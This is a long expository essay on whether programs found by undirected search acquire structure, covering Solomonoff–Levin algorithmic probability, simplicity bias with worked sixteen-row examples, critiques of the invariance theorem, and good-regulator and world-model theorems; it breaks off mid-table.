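# Why programs found by trial and error tend to have structure

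## The claim and the words needed to test it

Trial and error can produce working programs without a designer. A process generates candidates without foresight, a test scores them, and those with good scores survive. Natural selection works roughly like this, and engineers have used the same method to obtain circuits, computer code and the weights of neural networks. Researchers in computability theory, statistics and evolutionary biology have written extensively about whether the survivors have any internal order, and whether that order has anything to do with the world the test comes from. Two readers of a blog post also discussed this, informally and very briefly.

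The post is *Spaghetti Towers* (2018), by the blogger eukaryote, which appeared on the forum LessWrong. Around 2023, Johannes C. Mayer added a comment with a thought experiment. Someone who wants a program for a task T builds a program A by trying random changes. Running A produces a second program, B, and B's score on T shows how well the latest change to A worked. Mayer thought that even if T is complicated and A has no structure, B would have a lot of regularity, though it would not be good code by human standards. His reason was that T and its environment have regularity, and only changes that fit them survive. Suppose the environment offers two obvious actions, and a simple solution to T performs them in a sequence that depends on the context. Then changes to A that capture part of this division into two actions should score better than changes that ignore it.

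The post itself suggests the opposite. In the pattern eukaryote describes, someone builds the first part of a system, and someone else later adds a second part that relies on it for convenience. Changing the first part could now break the second, so the next builder leaves both alone and adds a third. After enough rounds, nobody can tell which early parts are safe to change. The post's examples include more or less all of biology and the codebases of large companies. One commenter, sirjackholland, calculated that if each shortcut is harmless with probability 0.99, about 70 of them together are more likely than not to cause trouble. Another, Martin Sustrik, gave the example of the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which runs from the brain down into the chest before turning back up to the larynx.

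These examples were picked because they are tangles, so they don't show how often haphazard building produces one. eukaryote said as much in a later review of the post, calling it an abstract piece that made no particular claims. The two pictures also may not conflict. In the discussion under *The Plan 2023 Version*, another LessWrong post, a commenter argues that a spaghetti tower only looks like an arbitrary mess to outsiders. The commenter says that the tower "necessarily" reflects the structure of its domain to the extent that it performs well there, though the comment does not really justify so strong a word. The commenter adds that a programmer who knows their own nightmarish database can see the order in it.

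About a year after Mayer's comment, David James, whose background is in software engineering and machine learning, asked whether anyone could do more than call the claim likely, and offered the start of an argument. If the process behind A favors shorter programs, it will tend to find short descriptions that fit T. A description that is both short and correct must owe its shortness to some mixture of two factors: simple underlying laws in the environment that the program has picked up, and clever compression, meaning algorithmic tricks that make the program smaller. James thought this was true but did not want to settle it too quickly. He asked whether there might be more than two factors, and whether a program could get the structure wrong and make up for it with very good compression, as when a few lines unfold into a big ball of mud that happens to solve the task. Unfolding takes time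 and memory, so a penalty on both might weed such programs out. It might also weed out good programs, since one that derives useful approximations from first principles also needs a lot of time and memory at the start, which it makes up for by using the approximations often.

James's assumption changes Mayer's argument more than it appears to. Mayer argued from the environment, through the test, to the program, without assuming any preference. James assumed that the search itself has a preference, and order that comes from this preference would exist even if the test had contributed little.

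### Definitions

Vague descriptions of code as tangled can mislead even experts. A Busy Beaver is the program that runs longest before halting, among all halting programs with the same number of states. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectured that these programs would be "spaghetti code", with no clean division into main routines and subroutines. *Spaghetti Code Conjecture False* (2021) argues against this by turning the conjecture into predictions about a program's control flow graph, whose arrows show which part can pass control to which. Joshua Zelinsky had earlier made a narrower conjecture, that every node in a Busy Beaver's graph can be reached from every other. A person can check whether that is true, and Mayer's claim needs to be put in terms that can also be checked.

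A program is any finite set of instructions or settings that turns inputs into outputs. Python scripts, neural network weights and evolved circuits are all programs in this sense. Undirected search generates candidate programs by blind draws, enumeration or random changes, without predicting which will do well, and the only information it uses about them is their scores. The filter is the test of task performance used to choose which candidates to keep. The environment is the process that produces both the cases in the test and the cases the program will be run on later. Generalisation is good performance on cases that were not in the test.

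The Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?* has an example of search and filter together. The search starts from a rule under which any pattern dies out at once, and changes one randomly chosen outcome in the rule at a time. The filter accepts a change only if the pattern then lives at least as long as before, but not forever. The procedure tests only the immediate effect of each change, yet it still arrives at rules whose patterns live much longer.

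Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed code. The choice of code matters for small objects, since a code can reserve a short word for any particular object, though not for many at once. There are only 255 strings of fewer than 8 bits, counting the empty one, so no code can give descriptions that short to more than 255 of the 65,536 possible 16-bit strings. Most objects do not compress, so a compressible program found by trial and error needs an explanation.

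"Structure" can mean at least three things. One is regular text, which a program has if its text can be compressed. For example, a thousand consecutive lines that each read "add 1" can be shortened to "repeat 'add 1' a thousand times".

A program's behaviour is regular if something much shorter than its full table of inputs and outputs can produce that table. For example, a program with twenty yes/no inputs might report whether the number of yeses is odd. Its table has 1,048,576 rows, but the rule fits in a sentence. A network could compute the same table with weights that look like noise, in which case its behaviour would be regular even though its text, the weights, would not be.

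A program has matching parts if separable parts of it correspond to parts of the task or the environment. For example, a program that totals a restaurant bill and divides it among the diners might have one routine for adding and one for dividing. Someone could replace the second, say to let the host pay nothing, without changing the first. A single enormous list of bills and answers would give the same results without such parts. This is the kind of structure Mayer had in mind with the two actions. The task may not fully determine what the parts are, however. A commenter under *The Plan 2023 Version* compares the pectoral fins of fish with the flippers of dolphins, which do similar jobs. The fin is a set of parallel rays worked by muscles inside the body, while the flipper descends from a foreleg and has fingers, with muscles of its own. Some such limb is useful for swimming, but how it is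 divided depends largely on the animal's ancestry.

None of this makes a program readable, in the sense that a person can follow how it works. Mayer expected the search to find structure that no human designer would choose. *All of Johannes C. Mayer's Comments + Replies* gives the example of a neural network that does modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Translated into Python, the network's method would be orderly but harder to understand than the obvious few lines of code. Steven Byrnes replied that the example is untypical, because the obvious program has no unlabelled parameters. For a realistic task such as classifying images, he would compare a network of 100 million weights with five million lines of Python containing a million nonsense variable names, a case where he thinks using Python makes the program only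 a little easier to understand.

The three kinds of structure can conflict. James's preference for short programs, if it is strong, leads towards regular behaviour but away from regular text. Any program much shorter than its own table has regular behaviour by definition. But the text of the shortest program for a job can't be compressed by much more than the size of a small decompressor, because otherwise the compressed text and the decompressor together would make a shorter program.

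### What the filter forces and what the search favours

If every program that passes the filter has some property, then the filter forces that property, regardless of how the search works. A filter that checks only outputs forces the outputs on the tested cases. It doesn't force the text of the program, because adding a thousand random instructions that the program never reaches leaves the score unchanged. It also doesn't force matching parts, because a plain list of answers passes too, unless a limit on size rules the list out.

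Where only some survivors have a property, the chance of finding it depends on the prior over programs, the probability with which the search proposes each program before any filtering. For independent draws,

P(structured | passes) = P(structured and passes) / P(passes).

The filter determines which programs pass, and the prior determines how much weight each of them gets in the two probabilities on the right. Without a stated prior, "a random program that solves T" is undefined, because infinitely many programs solve T and they can't all have equal weight. James's preference for short programs is one possible prior. In a search that proceeds by small changes, such as the Wolfram Institute's, each proposal also depends on what survived earlier, so the search path adds its own bias.

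Mayer's comment makes two comparisons. The first is that B will be closer to what a human designer would write than a randomly sampled program is. The filter may be enough to support this, because B and the designer's program both have to pass it and the random program does not. Mayer also expected B to be closer to a readable program than the average program that solves T. The filter cannot support this second, stronger comparison, because every program in that average has passed it too, so any advantage B has over the others must come from the search. Mayer partly recognized this, and ended by doubting that trial and error amounts to sampling evenly from all programs of a given size. The second comparison depends on that doubt being right.

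### Sixteen rows

In a small example, each program has four yes/no inputs, a, b, c and d, and one yes/no output. There are 16 combinations of inputs, so a full table of outputs has 16 rows, and there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible tables. Each program is one of these tables. In this environment, the right answer is always the value of a. The filter tests the 8 rows in which d is "no" and keeps only programs that get all 8 right.

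That leaves 2^8 = 256 tables, one for every way of filling in the other 8 rows. Suppose the search proposes all tables with equal probability. On any unseen row, 128 of the survivors output yes and 128 output no, so a randomly chosen survivor has a 50% chance of being right. On average it gets 4 of the 8 unseen rows right, the same as with no filter, and only one survivor in 256 gets all of them right. A stricter filter does not help. If it tests 15 rows, two tables survive, and they give opposite answers on the sixteenth.

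So filtering alone has not produced generalisation, even though the environment could hardly be more regular. It has produced half of what Mayer expected. The typical survivor has picked up the environment's order on the tested rows, where it copies *a*, but its outputs on all other rows are noise.

In the next case, only the search changes. Before each proposal, it tosses a fair coin. On heads, it draws from the ten tables that depend on at most one input: always yes, always no, and the copy and opposite of each input. On tails, it draws from all 65,536 tables. Of the ten, only "copy a" passes the filter. The probability that a proposal comes from the ten and passes is therefore 1/2 × 1/10, or 5 per cent, while the probability that it comes from the full set and passes is 1/2 × 1/256, or about 0.2 per cent. Roughly 96 per cent of survivors are now "copy a" drawn from the ten, and the average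 survivor gets about 7.85 of the 8 unseen rows right.

The improvement depends on the environment matching the search's bias. Suppose the right answer had been "yes when a and d differ". On the tested rows, where d is always "no", this rule gives the same answers as "copy a", so the filter would keep the same programs in the same proportions. But "copy a" is wrong on every unseen row, and the survivors would average only about 0.15 correct answers on those 8 rows, far worse than coin flips. The even-handed search would score 4 in either environment. This is a small instance of the no-free-lunch theorems.

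However, the even-handed search treats all tables alike. A search that draws programs in an ordinary language by picking instructions at random might favor some tables, because many more programs compute those tables than compute others.

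## Random programs favour simple outputs: Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Levin (1964 to 1974, with later criticism)

A search that picks instructions at random is more likely to produce some outputs than others. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed a way to work out which ones, by giving each sequence of symbols a probability based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal machine print it. A universal machine is a computer that can imitate any other computer, given a description of it. An ordinary laptop would be one if it had unlimited memory.

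Solomonoff offered few rigorous results. Andrei Kolmogorov in 1965 and Gregory Chaitin in 1969 independently arrived at the measure of complexity behind the idea. Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin then supplied much of the missing mathematics, partly in a dissertation of January 1971 that appeared in English in 2010 as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*.

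### Typing pi

Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution's Speed* explains the idea with a monkey at a keyboard. Even with only ten keys, one for each digit, the monkey's chance of directly typing the first 15,000 digits of pi is 1 in 10^15,000, because it has to hit the right key 15,000 times.

If a computer instead runs whatever the monkey types as a C program, the monkey can produce the same 15,000 digits by typing a program of 133 characters. On a keyboard with 100 keys, the chance of typing that program is 1 in 100^133, or 1 in 10^266. The monkey will still never manage it, but its chance is 10^14,734 times higher than before. For a string of 15,000 digits rolled on a fair ten-sided die, the chance would almost certainly not rise, because the shortest program that prints such a string usually quotes it in full.

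The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine. It is low for the digits of pi and high for the digits from the die. The length of any program that outputs x is an upper limit on K(x), but no procedure computes K(x) for every x. To be sure that no shorter program outputs x, one would have to know what all the shorter programs do. Some of them run forever, and there is no general way to tell which.

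### Where a program ends

To turn this into a probability, replace the monkey with a fair coin and feed the flips to the machine as bits. The machine then needs some way to tell where a program stops. The usual choice is a prefix machine, on which no valid program is the beginning of another valid program. As Vitányi (2012), in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability*, explains, such a machine reads exactly the bits of a program p and no further, whatever flips come afterwards. The chance that the flips begin with p is 2^(−length of p). Adding this up over every program that outputs x gives the algorithmic probability of x:

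P(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p that output x.

The probabilities of all outputs sum to at most 1, because no sequence of flips can begin with two different valid programs. The sum is less than 1 if some flips start a computation that never halts. Vitányi notes that on a plain machine without the prefix rule, the sum over all halting programs is infinite, so it can't serve as a probability.

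A search that draws strings of a fixed length has the same bias. Suppose it draws 40-bit strings, all equally likely, and runs each on a prefix machine, and that one 10-bit program solves the task. Every 40-bit string that begins with those 10 bits also solves it, since the machine never reads the other 30. There are 2^30 such strings, or about 1.07 billion. A 25-bit solution leaves only 15 bits unread, so just 2^15 strings, or 32,768, begin with it. The search therefore finds the 10-bit solution 32,768 times as often as any particular 25-bit solution.

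This search favours short programs even though all 40-bit strings have the same chance, because short programs leave more bits free. So James's assumption, that the process behind A favours shorter programs, can hold without any penalty on length. It doesn't hold for every kind of program. The full tables in the sixteen-row example had no padding, so drawing them evenly favoured none of them.

### Levin's coding theorem

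P(x) adds up contributions from infinitely many programs, and K(x) depends only on the shortest. Levin's coding theorem, from 1974, shows that the two nevertheless carry almost the same information:

−log2 P(x) = K(x), up to a constant that does not depend on x.

P(x) is 2^(−K(x)) times a factor that stays between fixed limits. If one output has a complexity of 20 bits and another has 100, the first is 2^80 times as likely, to within a constant factor.

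One half of the proof is immediate. The shortest program for x is among the programs in the sum, so P(x) is at least 2^(−K(x)). The other half has to rule out an x that is likely only because a great many long programs print it, and that has no short program of its own. Vitányi does this with a code that gives likely outputs short codewords. Since the probabilities add up to at most 1, there is room for a code in which the codeword for x has at most log2(1/P(x)) + 2 bits. A decoder for this code is itself a program, with some fixed length c. Placing the decoder in front of the codeword gives a program that prints x, so

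K(x) ≤ log2(1/P(x)) + 2 + c.

No program can compute P(x) exactly, so the decoder estimates it by running all programs side by side, a few steps of each at a time. Whenever a program halts with output x, the decoder adds that program's share to a running estimate of P(x). Each time the estimate rises past a larger power of one half, say 2^(−k), the decoder reserves a codeword of k + 1 bits for x. The space it reserves for x never exceeds P(x), so it doesn't run out of codewords. The shortest codeword for x is within two bits of log2(1/P(x)).

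The second half of the proof implies that an output can be common only if it has a short program, even if many long programs also produce it. Suppose 2^20 different programs, each 50 bits long, print the same output x. Together they contribute 2^20 × 2^(−50) = 2^(−30) to the probability of x, so x must also have a program of about 30 bits, plus the constant.

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Jürgen Schmidhuber credits Chaitin with independent work on the theorem and adds that Chaitin credited Nicholas Pippenger. Schmidhuber also reports Péter Gács's finding that the theorem holds only in a slightly weaker form for machines that print an endless sequence instead of halting. The later theory of prediction uses these machines.

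The theorem also requires a universal machine. For more ordinary systems, such as simple equations with randomly chosen settings, *Simplicity Bias, Algorithmic Probability, and the Random Logistic Map* (Hamzi and Dingle, 2024) uses only an upper limit on the probability of complex outputs. The link between probabilities and code lengths also underlies minimum description length, a method of choosing the statistical hypothesis that allows the shortest description of the data.

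### When A writes B

In Mayer's thought experiment, running program A produces a second program, B, and B is scored on the task. If we ignore the scoring for now and generate A by coin flips, B is the x in Levin's theorem, and its probability is 2^(−K(B)), up to the constant factor.

Suppose B's text is 1,000 bits long. If the search generated that text directly at random, each possible text would have a probability of 2^(−1000). Fewer than 2^101 of the 2^1000 texts have a program of 100 bits or less, so the search would practically never find one. If a random A writes B instead, each of those compressible texts has a probability of at least 2^(−100). A text that repeats one instruction might have a 30-bit program, which would give it a probability of about one in a billion. So B tends towards regular text before any test has removed any candidates, even though A is random.

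Drawing A at random raises the chance of regular text from practically zero to something much larger, but it doesn't make irregular text rare. A universal machine also has programs that amount to "copy out the next 1,000 bits". If that instruction takes 20 bits, about one draw in a million starts with it and makes B pure noise. The search would then produce noise 1,000 times as often as the repetitive text above. Each noisy text is extremely unlikely, but there are about 2^1000 of them.

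Unlike the order Mayer expected, this regularity doesn't come from the task or its environment. It needn't include matching parts or even look orderly. The digits of pi, for example, count as regular because a short program can print them, but someone who didn't recognise them would probably take them for noise.

### One simple program against many complex ones

The filter removes every B that fails the task and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, so the survivor with the lowest K is the most probable, up to the constant factor. A typical survivor may still be complex, because there may be so many complex survivors that together they are more probable than the simplest one. In the padding count, 32,768 different 25-bit solutions, or one in every 1,024 possible 25-bit strings, would have been enough to match the probability of the 10-bit solution.

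Chernowitz (2026), in *Leveraged Learning*, gives figures for the 65,536 tables in the sixteen-row example, a set small enough to list completely. He sorted the tables by the size of the smallest circuit that computes each one, counting two-input AND gates and treating the reversal of a signal as free. He then gave each table a weight that falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, with every gate. He calls the total weight at each size the "Occam mass", after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations.

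| AND gates needed | Number of tables | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4.1% |
| 1 | 48 | 7.2% |
| 2 | 256 | 14.1% |
| 3 | 940 | 19.0% |
| 4 | 2,336 | 17.4% |
| 5 | 6,464 | 17.7% |
| 6 | 10,616 | 10.7% |
| 7 | 18,984 | 7.0% |
| 8 | 17,680 | 2.4% |
| 9 | 7,882 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 320 | under 0.1% |

The ten tables that need no gates are those that depend on at most one input. Each has about 20 times the weight of a table that needs three gates. But there are 94 times as many three-gate tables, so together they have more than four times the total weight of the ten. A search with this prior would draw one of the ten simplest tables only about 4 per cent of the time.

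Adding the filter from the sixteen-row example raises that figure but doesn't reverse the pattern. As before, "copy a" is the only one of the ten simplest tables that is right whenever *d* is "no". Two one-gate tables also pass, "a and not d" and "a or d", as do eight two-gate tables, such as "a, unless b and d are both yes". If "copy a" has a weight of 1, the two one-gate tables together have 2/e, or about 0.74, and the eight two-gate tables have 8/e^2, or about 1.08. So "copy a" makes up at most 35 per cent of survivors, before counting any table with three or more gates, even though the prior favours simplicity and the rule is as simple as possible. If "copy a" is the right answer everywhere, the one-gate tables still get 4 of the 8 unseen rows right, and the two-gate tables get 6.

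How far the aggregate departs from the simplest case depends on the prior. Chernowitz also sorted the same tables by the degree of the polynomial that represents each one. He divided a fixed total weight among the degrees so that each table has less weight than any table of lower degree. The two tables of degree zero have 14.7 per cent of the total, the 30 of degree one have 38.6 per cent, and the 2,016 of degree two have 37.5 per cent. The simplest tables have a larger share here than in the circuit count, but the degree-one and degree-two groups each still outweigh them.

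The two measures also rank tables differently. The rule "yes if an odd number of inputs are yes" is a polynomial of degree one, which puts it among the 32 simplest tables by one measure. But the same rule takes nine AND gates when it is built from circuits that compare two inputs at a time.

### The choice of machine

K(x) seems to avoid this kind of disagreement, because a universal machine can use any method of description that another machine can. If machine U can imitate machine V with a 500-bit program, then K(x) on U is at most 500 bits more than K(x) on V, for every x. This is the invariance theorem, and many authors take it to mean that the choice of machine hardly matters.

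*Solomonoff Induction* (Tom Sterkenburg, 2026) describes a loophole in this argument. For two fixed machines, the difference per symbol shrinks to zero as sequences get longer, but someone who chooses the machine after fixing the sequence can make the difference as large as they like. For any B, however complicated, they can define a machine that prints B when the first bit is 0, and otherwise drops the first bit and behaves like an ordinary universal machine. This machine is also universal, but B has a complexity of one bit on it, and a random A produces B at least half the time.

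The same loophole weakens the guarantees about prediction. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, explains that Solomonoff's method can do worse than a rival predictor by at most a fixed total amount, which depends on how long a description of the rival is on the chosen machine. A bad choice of machine can make that amount arbitrarily large. Averaging over all universal machines replaces the choice of machine with an equivalent choice of weights, because Young proved that such averages give exactly the same class of predictors as single universal machines.

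Defenders have two main replies. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. They suggest putting existing knowledge before the data, in the extreme case all of science, so that the sequence is never short. They concede that there is no agreed formal definition of a "natural" machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) instead counts something as a prediction of the theory only if it holds for every universal machine.

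Neither reply helps much with programs found by trial and error. B is a single finite object, and its complexity may be no larger than the constant in the invariance theorem, so almost no claim about it holds on every universal machine. But a real search runs in a particular language, which normally nobody chose with the finished B in mind. The coding theorem applies to that language if it is universal and its programs mark their own ends. The theorem shows that the search favours programs with short descriptions in that language, though a person might not call those programs orderly.

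### Putnam's diagonal argument

Solomonoff wanted a way to predict how a sequence continues. His method compares the total weight of the programs that output the bits seen so far followed by a 1 with the total weight of those that output the same bits followed by a 0. If a computable rule generates the sequence, the predictions eventually become correct.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already published an argument against anything of this kind in 1963, aimed at Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. Putnam argued that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg gives a short proof. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence one bit at a time, always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of 50 per cent or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never rates the next bit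 as more likely than not, so it never learns the pattern.

Levin's version of the theory tries to get around this by relaxing the requirements. His probabilities need not be computable, as long as some program can approach them with estimates that only rise. They may also add up to less than 1, which allows for machines that stop printing. This larger class has universal members, which give every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other member gives it.

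A prediction, however, is one of these probabilities divided by another, and estimates of a ratio can fall as well as rise. Sterkenburg shows that this brings back Putnam's problem. If a program could approach the predictions from below, it could write 1s until the estimated chance of another 1 passed one half, then write a 0 and start again. The result would be a computable sequence on which the predictor is wrong infinitely often, although the predictor is supposed to learn every computable sequence. So no such program exists. A program can at most produce estimates that eventually settle on the right value, without any sign of when they have done so.

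The usual reply is that practical systems can approximate the ideal, for example by limiting how long each program may run. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that this conflicts with the earlier reply about the choice of machine, which relied on predictions from different machines converging in the long run. Computable approximations don't converge in this way, so a defender can use only one of the two replies.

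Putnam's argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use P(x) as a universal method of prediction, but a much smaller one for the claim that random programs favour simple outputs. We can draw an output with probability P(x) by flipping coins and running the machine, without computing P(x). Some runs will never halt, so a real search has to cut off long runs, and it will miss any output that only very slow programs produce.

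### Does the theory justify Occam's razor?

Sterkenburg argues that a preference for simplicity is not what makes Solomonoff's method work. Many authors have seen a justification of Occam's razor in the theory, because the method gives more weight to shorter descriptions and provably learns every computable pattern.

His argument starts from the proof that the method is reliable. A predictor can combine many others by giving each a starting weight and then shifting weight towards those that do well. Its logarithmic loss on each bit is −log2 of the probability it gave to the bit that came. Over any sequence, the combined predictor's total loss exceeds that of any component predictor by at most −log2 of that component's starting weight. If a component starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the combined predictor's loss can therefore never be more than 10 bits higher. The proof requires only that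 every component has some weight above zero. Giving larger weights to simpler components lowers the limit on extra loss relative to those components and raises it for others. But the method would still learn every computable pattern if some complicated components had the largest weights.

The description in terms of short programs is also optional. Suppose the coin that feeds the machine comes up 0 nine times in ten. A 25-bit program made only of 0s then has a chance of about 7 per cent, while a 10-bit program made only of 1s has a chance of one in ten billion, so length no longer determines which program is likelier. But Sterkenburg cites a theorem, proved partly in his own earlier work, that biased and fair coins lead to exactly the same class of predictors, taking all suitable universal machines together. What makes these predictors good therefore can't depend on a preference for short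 programs, because the same predictors can be described without one.

He adds that every predictor favours data that are short in some code, since any set of probabilities corresponds to a set of code lengths. Saying that a predictor prefers simplicity is therefore not very informative unless we also specify the code.

Solomonoff called algorithmic probability a kind of "gold standard" for induction systems, an ideal that working methods should approach even if they never reach it. Sterkenburg replies that this standard rules out no computable method, because for any such method someone can choose a universal machine and a set of limits that make it an approximation of Solomonoff's. The ideal was attractive because it learns every computable pattern, and no computable method can do that, however closely it approximates the ideal.

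This seems right, but it concerns whether simple programs are likely to be correct, while the padding count concerns which programs a search is likely to find. The count still holds for a prefix machine whose input bits come from fair coin flips. A search that runs such random programs will find a given short solution more often than a given long one, whether or not the short one will give correct answers on new cases. Sterkenburg recommends judging whether it will by working out what bias a learning method has and what kind of data that bias suits.

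## Does good performance force a program to model its environment? (1969 to 2026)

Mayer expected the test itself, rather than any bias in the search, to give programs the order of their environment. But a program may need to pick up little of that order to pass the test. In *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969), Herbert Simon, who worked in economics and artificial intelligence, described an ant walking home across a beach. Its path is irregular because it keeps turning to avoid pebbles and steep slopes. Yet the ant could be following a very simple rule, such as heading for the nest and stepping aside when something is in the way. Simon argued that most of the complexity in the path comes from the beach.

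The same rule would work on many beaches, and nobody could use it to draw a map of any of them. So a program can do well in a complicated environment without containing a description of it, at least if the task is as easy as walking home.

### The good regulator theorem

A year after Simon's book, the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have proved nearly the opposite in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They wrote that engineers had regarded building a model of a system as just one way to regulate it, but that it was in fact necessary. The paper has more than 1,700 citations, according to the LessWrong post *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*.

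The theorem has three variables. The system is in some state S, which varies at random. The regulator makes a response R, which may depend on S. Together, S and R determine an outcome Z. A good regulator keeps the outcome as predictable as possible, which means that it minimises the entropy of Z:

H(Z) = −sum of P(z) × log2 P(z), over all outcomes z.

The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same. The word "model" has an unusual meaning here. A regulator counts as a model of the system if its response R is a function of the system's state S, meaning that it always responds to a given state in the same way.

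The proof uses the fact that moving probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one lowers the entropy. Suppose a regulator alternates between two responses to the same state, and they lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by always making the response that leads to the more common outcome, so it isn't optimal. In an optimal regulator, all the responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Alternating between them would add complexity without lowering the entropy, so the simplest optimal regulator makes only one response to each state.

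For example, suppose half of all days are cold and half are mild. On mild days, a heating system leaves a room at 20 degrees. On cold days, it tosses a fair coin to choose between a setting that gives 20 degrees and one that gives 22. The room is at 20 degrees on three days out of four, and the entropy of its temperature is 0.81 bits. If the system always chose the 20-degree setting on cold days, the entropy would be zero.

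This proof is sound, but it doesn't support the paper's title, because the function from states to responses can be constant. If a cellar stays at 12 degrees without heating, whatever the weather, the simplest optimal regulator is a heater that is always off, and by Conant and Ashby's definition this heater is a model of the weather. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that such a definition applies even to systems that don't use an internal model. Entropy also doesn't depend on which outcome the regulator produces, so a room that is always at 45 degrees counts as perfectly regulated.

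The theorem doesn't guarantee any of the three kinds of structure. A system with a million unrelated states might need a million unrelated responses, and a regulator that listed them all would satisfy the theorem. The theorem rules out only randomness, and the filter alone isn't enough to do that, because a regulator that alternates between equally good responses performs as well as one that always picks the same response. To rule out randomness, Conant and Ashby had to add a preference for simple regulators, much as James added a preference for short programs.

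### Storing information before the task is known

In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (2021) tried to prove something closer to the claim in the original paper's title. In the original theorem, the regulator can respond directly to the system's state, S, so it has nothing to infer. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* describes an intermediate version of Wentworth's, in which the regulator receives only an observation X that gives imperfect information about S. His main change was to make the regulator store a summary M of X before it learns which task it faces. It then has to choose its response using only M and the task.

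Betting on the weather is a simple example. Suppose X is this evening's barometer reading and S is whether it will rain tomorrow. The regulator stores a note about the reading and can't look at the barometer again. In the morning, someone offers it a bet that pays 100 pence if it rains, at a price it didn't know when it stored the note. It should take the bet if the percentage chance of rain, given the reading, is higher than the price in pence. If one reading means a 60 per cent chance of rain and another means 70 per cent, then at a price of 65 pence it should refuse after the first reading and accept after the second, which it can't do if it stored the same note for both.

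If any price might come up, the notes must differ for any two readings that imply different chances of rain, but readings that imply the same chance can share a note. The smallest sufficient note therefore records only the probability of rain given the reading. In general, M must encode the whole probability distribution of S given X if the tasks are varied enough to distinguish any two distributions.

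The variety of tasks is essential. If the price were always 50 pence, a note of "bet" or "don't bet" would be enough, and the regulator would not need to record whether the chance of rain was 60 or 70 per cent.

Wentworth's theorem comes closer than the original to matching the regulator's parts to the environment's, because the regulator's memory has to correspond to something in the environment. But the theorem assumes that the memory is a separate part, so it can't show that trial and error would produce one. The memory can also use any code. A regulator that wrote a different meaningless string for each probability would do just as well, provided it could use the strings later.

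### Adapting to a changed environment

Later theorems use only an agent's choices and assume nothing about its parts. In machine learning, an agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that must cope with changes in how its environment works. The environment consists of variables, some of which cause others. The agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision, and a known utility function scores the result. For simplicity, they assume that the decision doesn't affect the variables that matter for the score. They also assume that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves, which excludes cases like the cellar.

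The changes are local interventions, each of which alters a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value. The agent knows which intervention, or which random mixture of interventions, is in force. Its average score must always be within δ of the best possible score. The shortfall is called regret, and a limit on it is called a regret bound.

If the regret is zero, the agent's decisions under all such mixtures determine both the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility, including variables the agent never observes. If the regret δ is small but not zero, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be undetectable. The result has exceptions only in finely tuned environments. For instance, a variable that changes the spread of an outcome but not its average might never change the best decision.

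The method is to find the mixture at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose carrying an umbrella is worth one point more than leaving it at home if it rains, and one point less if it doesn't. We want to find q, the probability of rain after someone seeds the clouds. We tell the agent that someone will seed the clouds on a fraction p of days, and that the other days will certainly be dry. On average, the umbrella is then worth

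p(2q − 1) − (1 − p)

points, which is zero when p = 1/(2q). If the agent starts taking the umbrella when p rises above 0.625, q must be 0.8. Repeating this with other interventions shows which variables affect which.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. If the doctor makes good decisions there without retraining, and would do so after many other changes too, the doctor must know roughly how the treatment, diseases and symptoms are related. The requirement is demanding because it covers interventions on every variable in the environment, so a good record on one ward wouldn't be enough to meet it.

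### Reading an environment off an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the goal instead of the environment, and lets the agent's actions affect what happens next. The paper is partly a response to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model.

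The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which state it is in. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to another state *s′* with a fixed probability p. Every state can be reached from every other by some sequence of actions. A goal is either a sequence of steps, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to a given depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance.

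To find p, Richens and colleagues give the agent a choice between two goals. Both require it to return to *s* and take action *a* there N times. It achieves one goal if at most k of the N attempts lead to *s′*, and the other if more than k do. Each goal requires a different first action, so that action shows which goal the agent has chosen. The agent can't influence the outcomes of the attempts, so its best choice is the likelier goal. As k rises from 0 to N, a perfect agent switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches the median number of attempts that lead to *s′*, which is close to Np.

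Suppose p is 0.7 and N is 10. The chance of at most 6 successes is 35 per cent, and the chance of at most 7 is 62 per cent, so a perfect agent switches at 7. Dividing by 10 gives the right answer. An agent with a δ of 0.5 can afford to pick the less likely goal if it is at least half as likely as the other. Such an agent could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8. In general,

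|estimate − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) ).

For a p of 0.7, this formula gives the following limits on the error:

| Attempts, N | Depth of goal, 2N + 1 | Perfect agent (δ = 0) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
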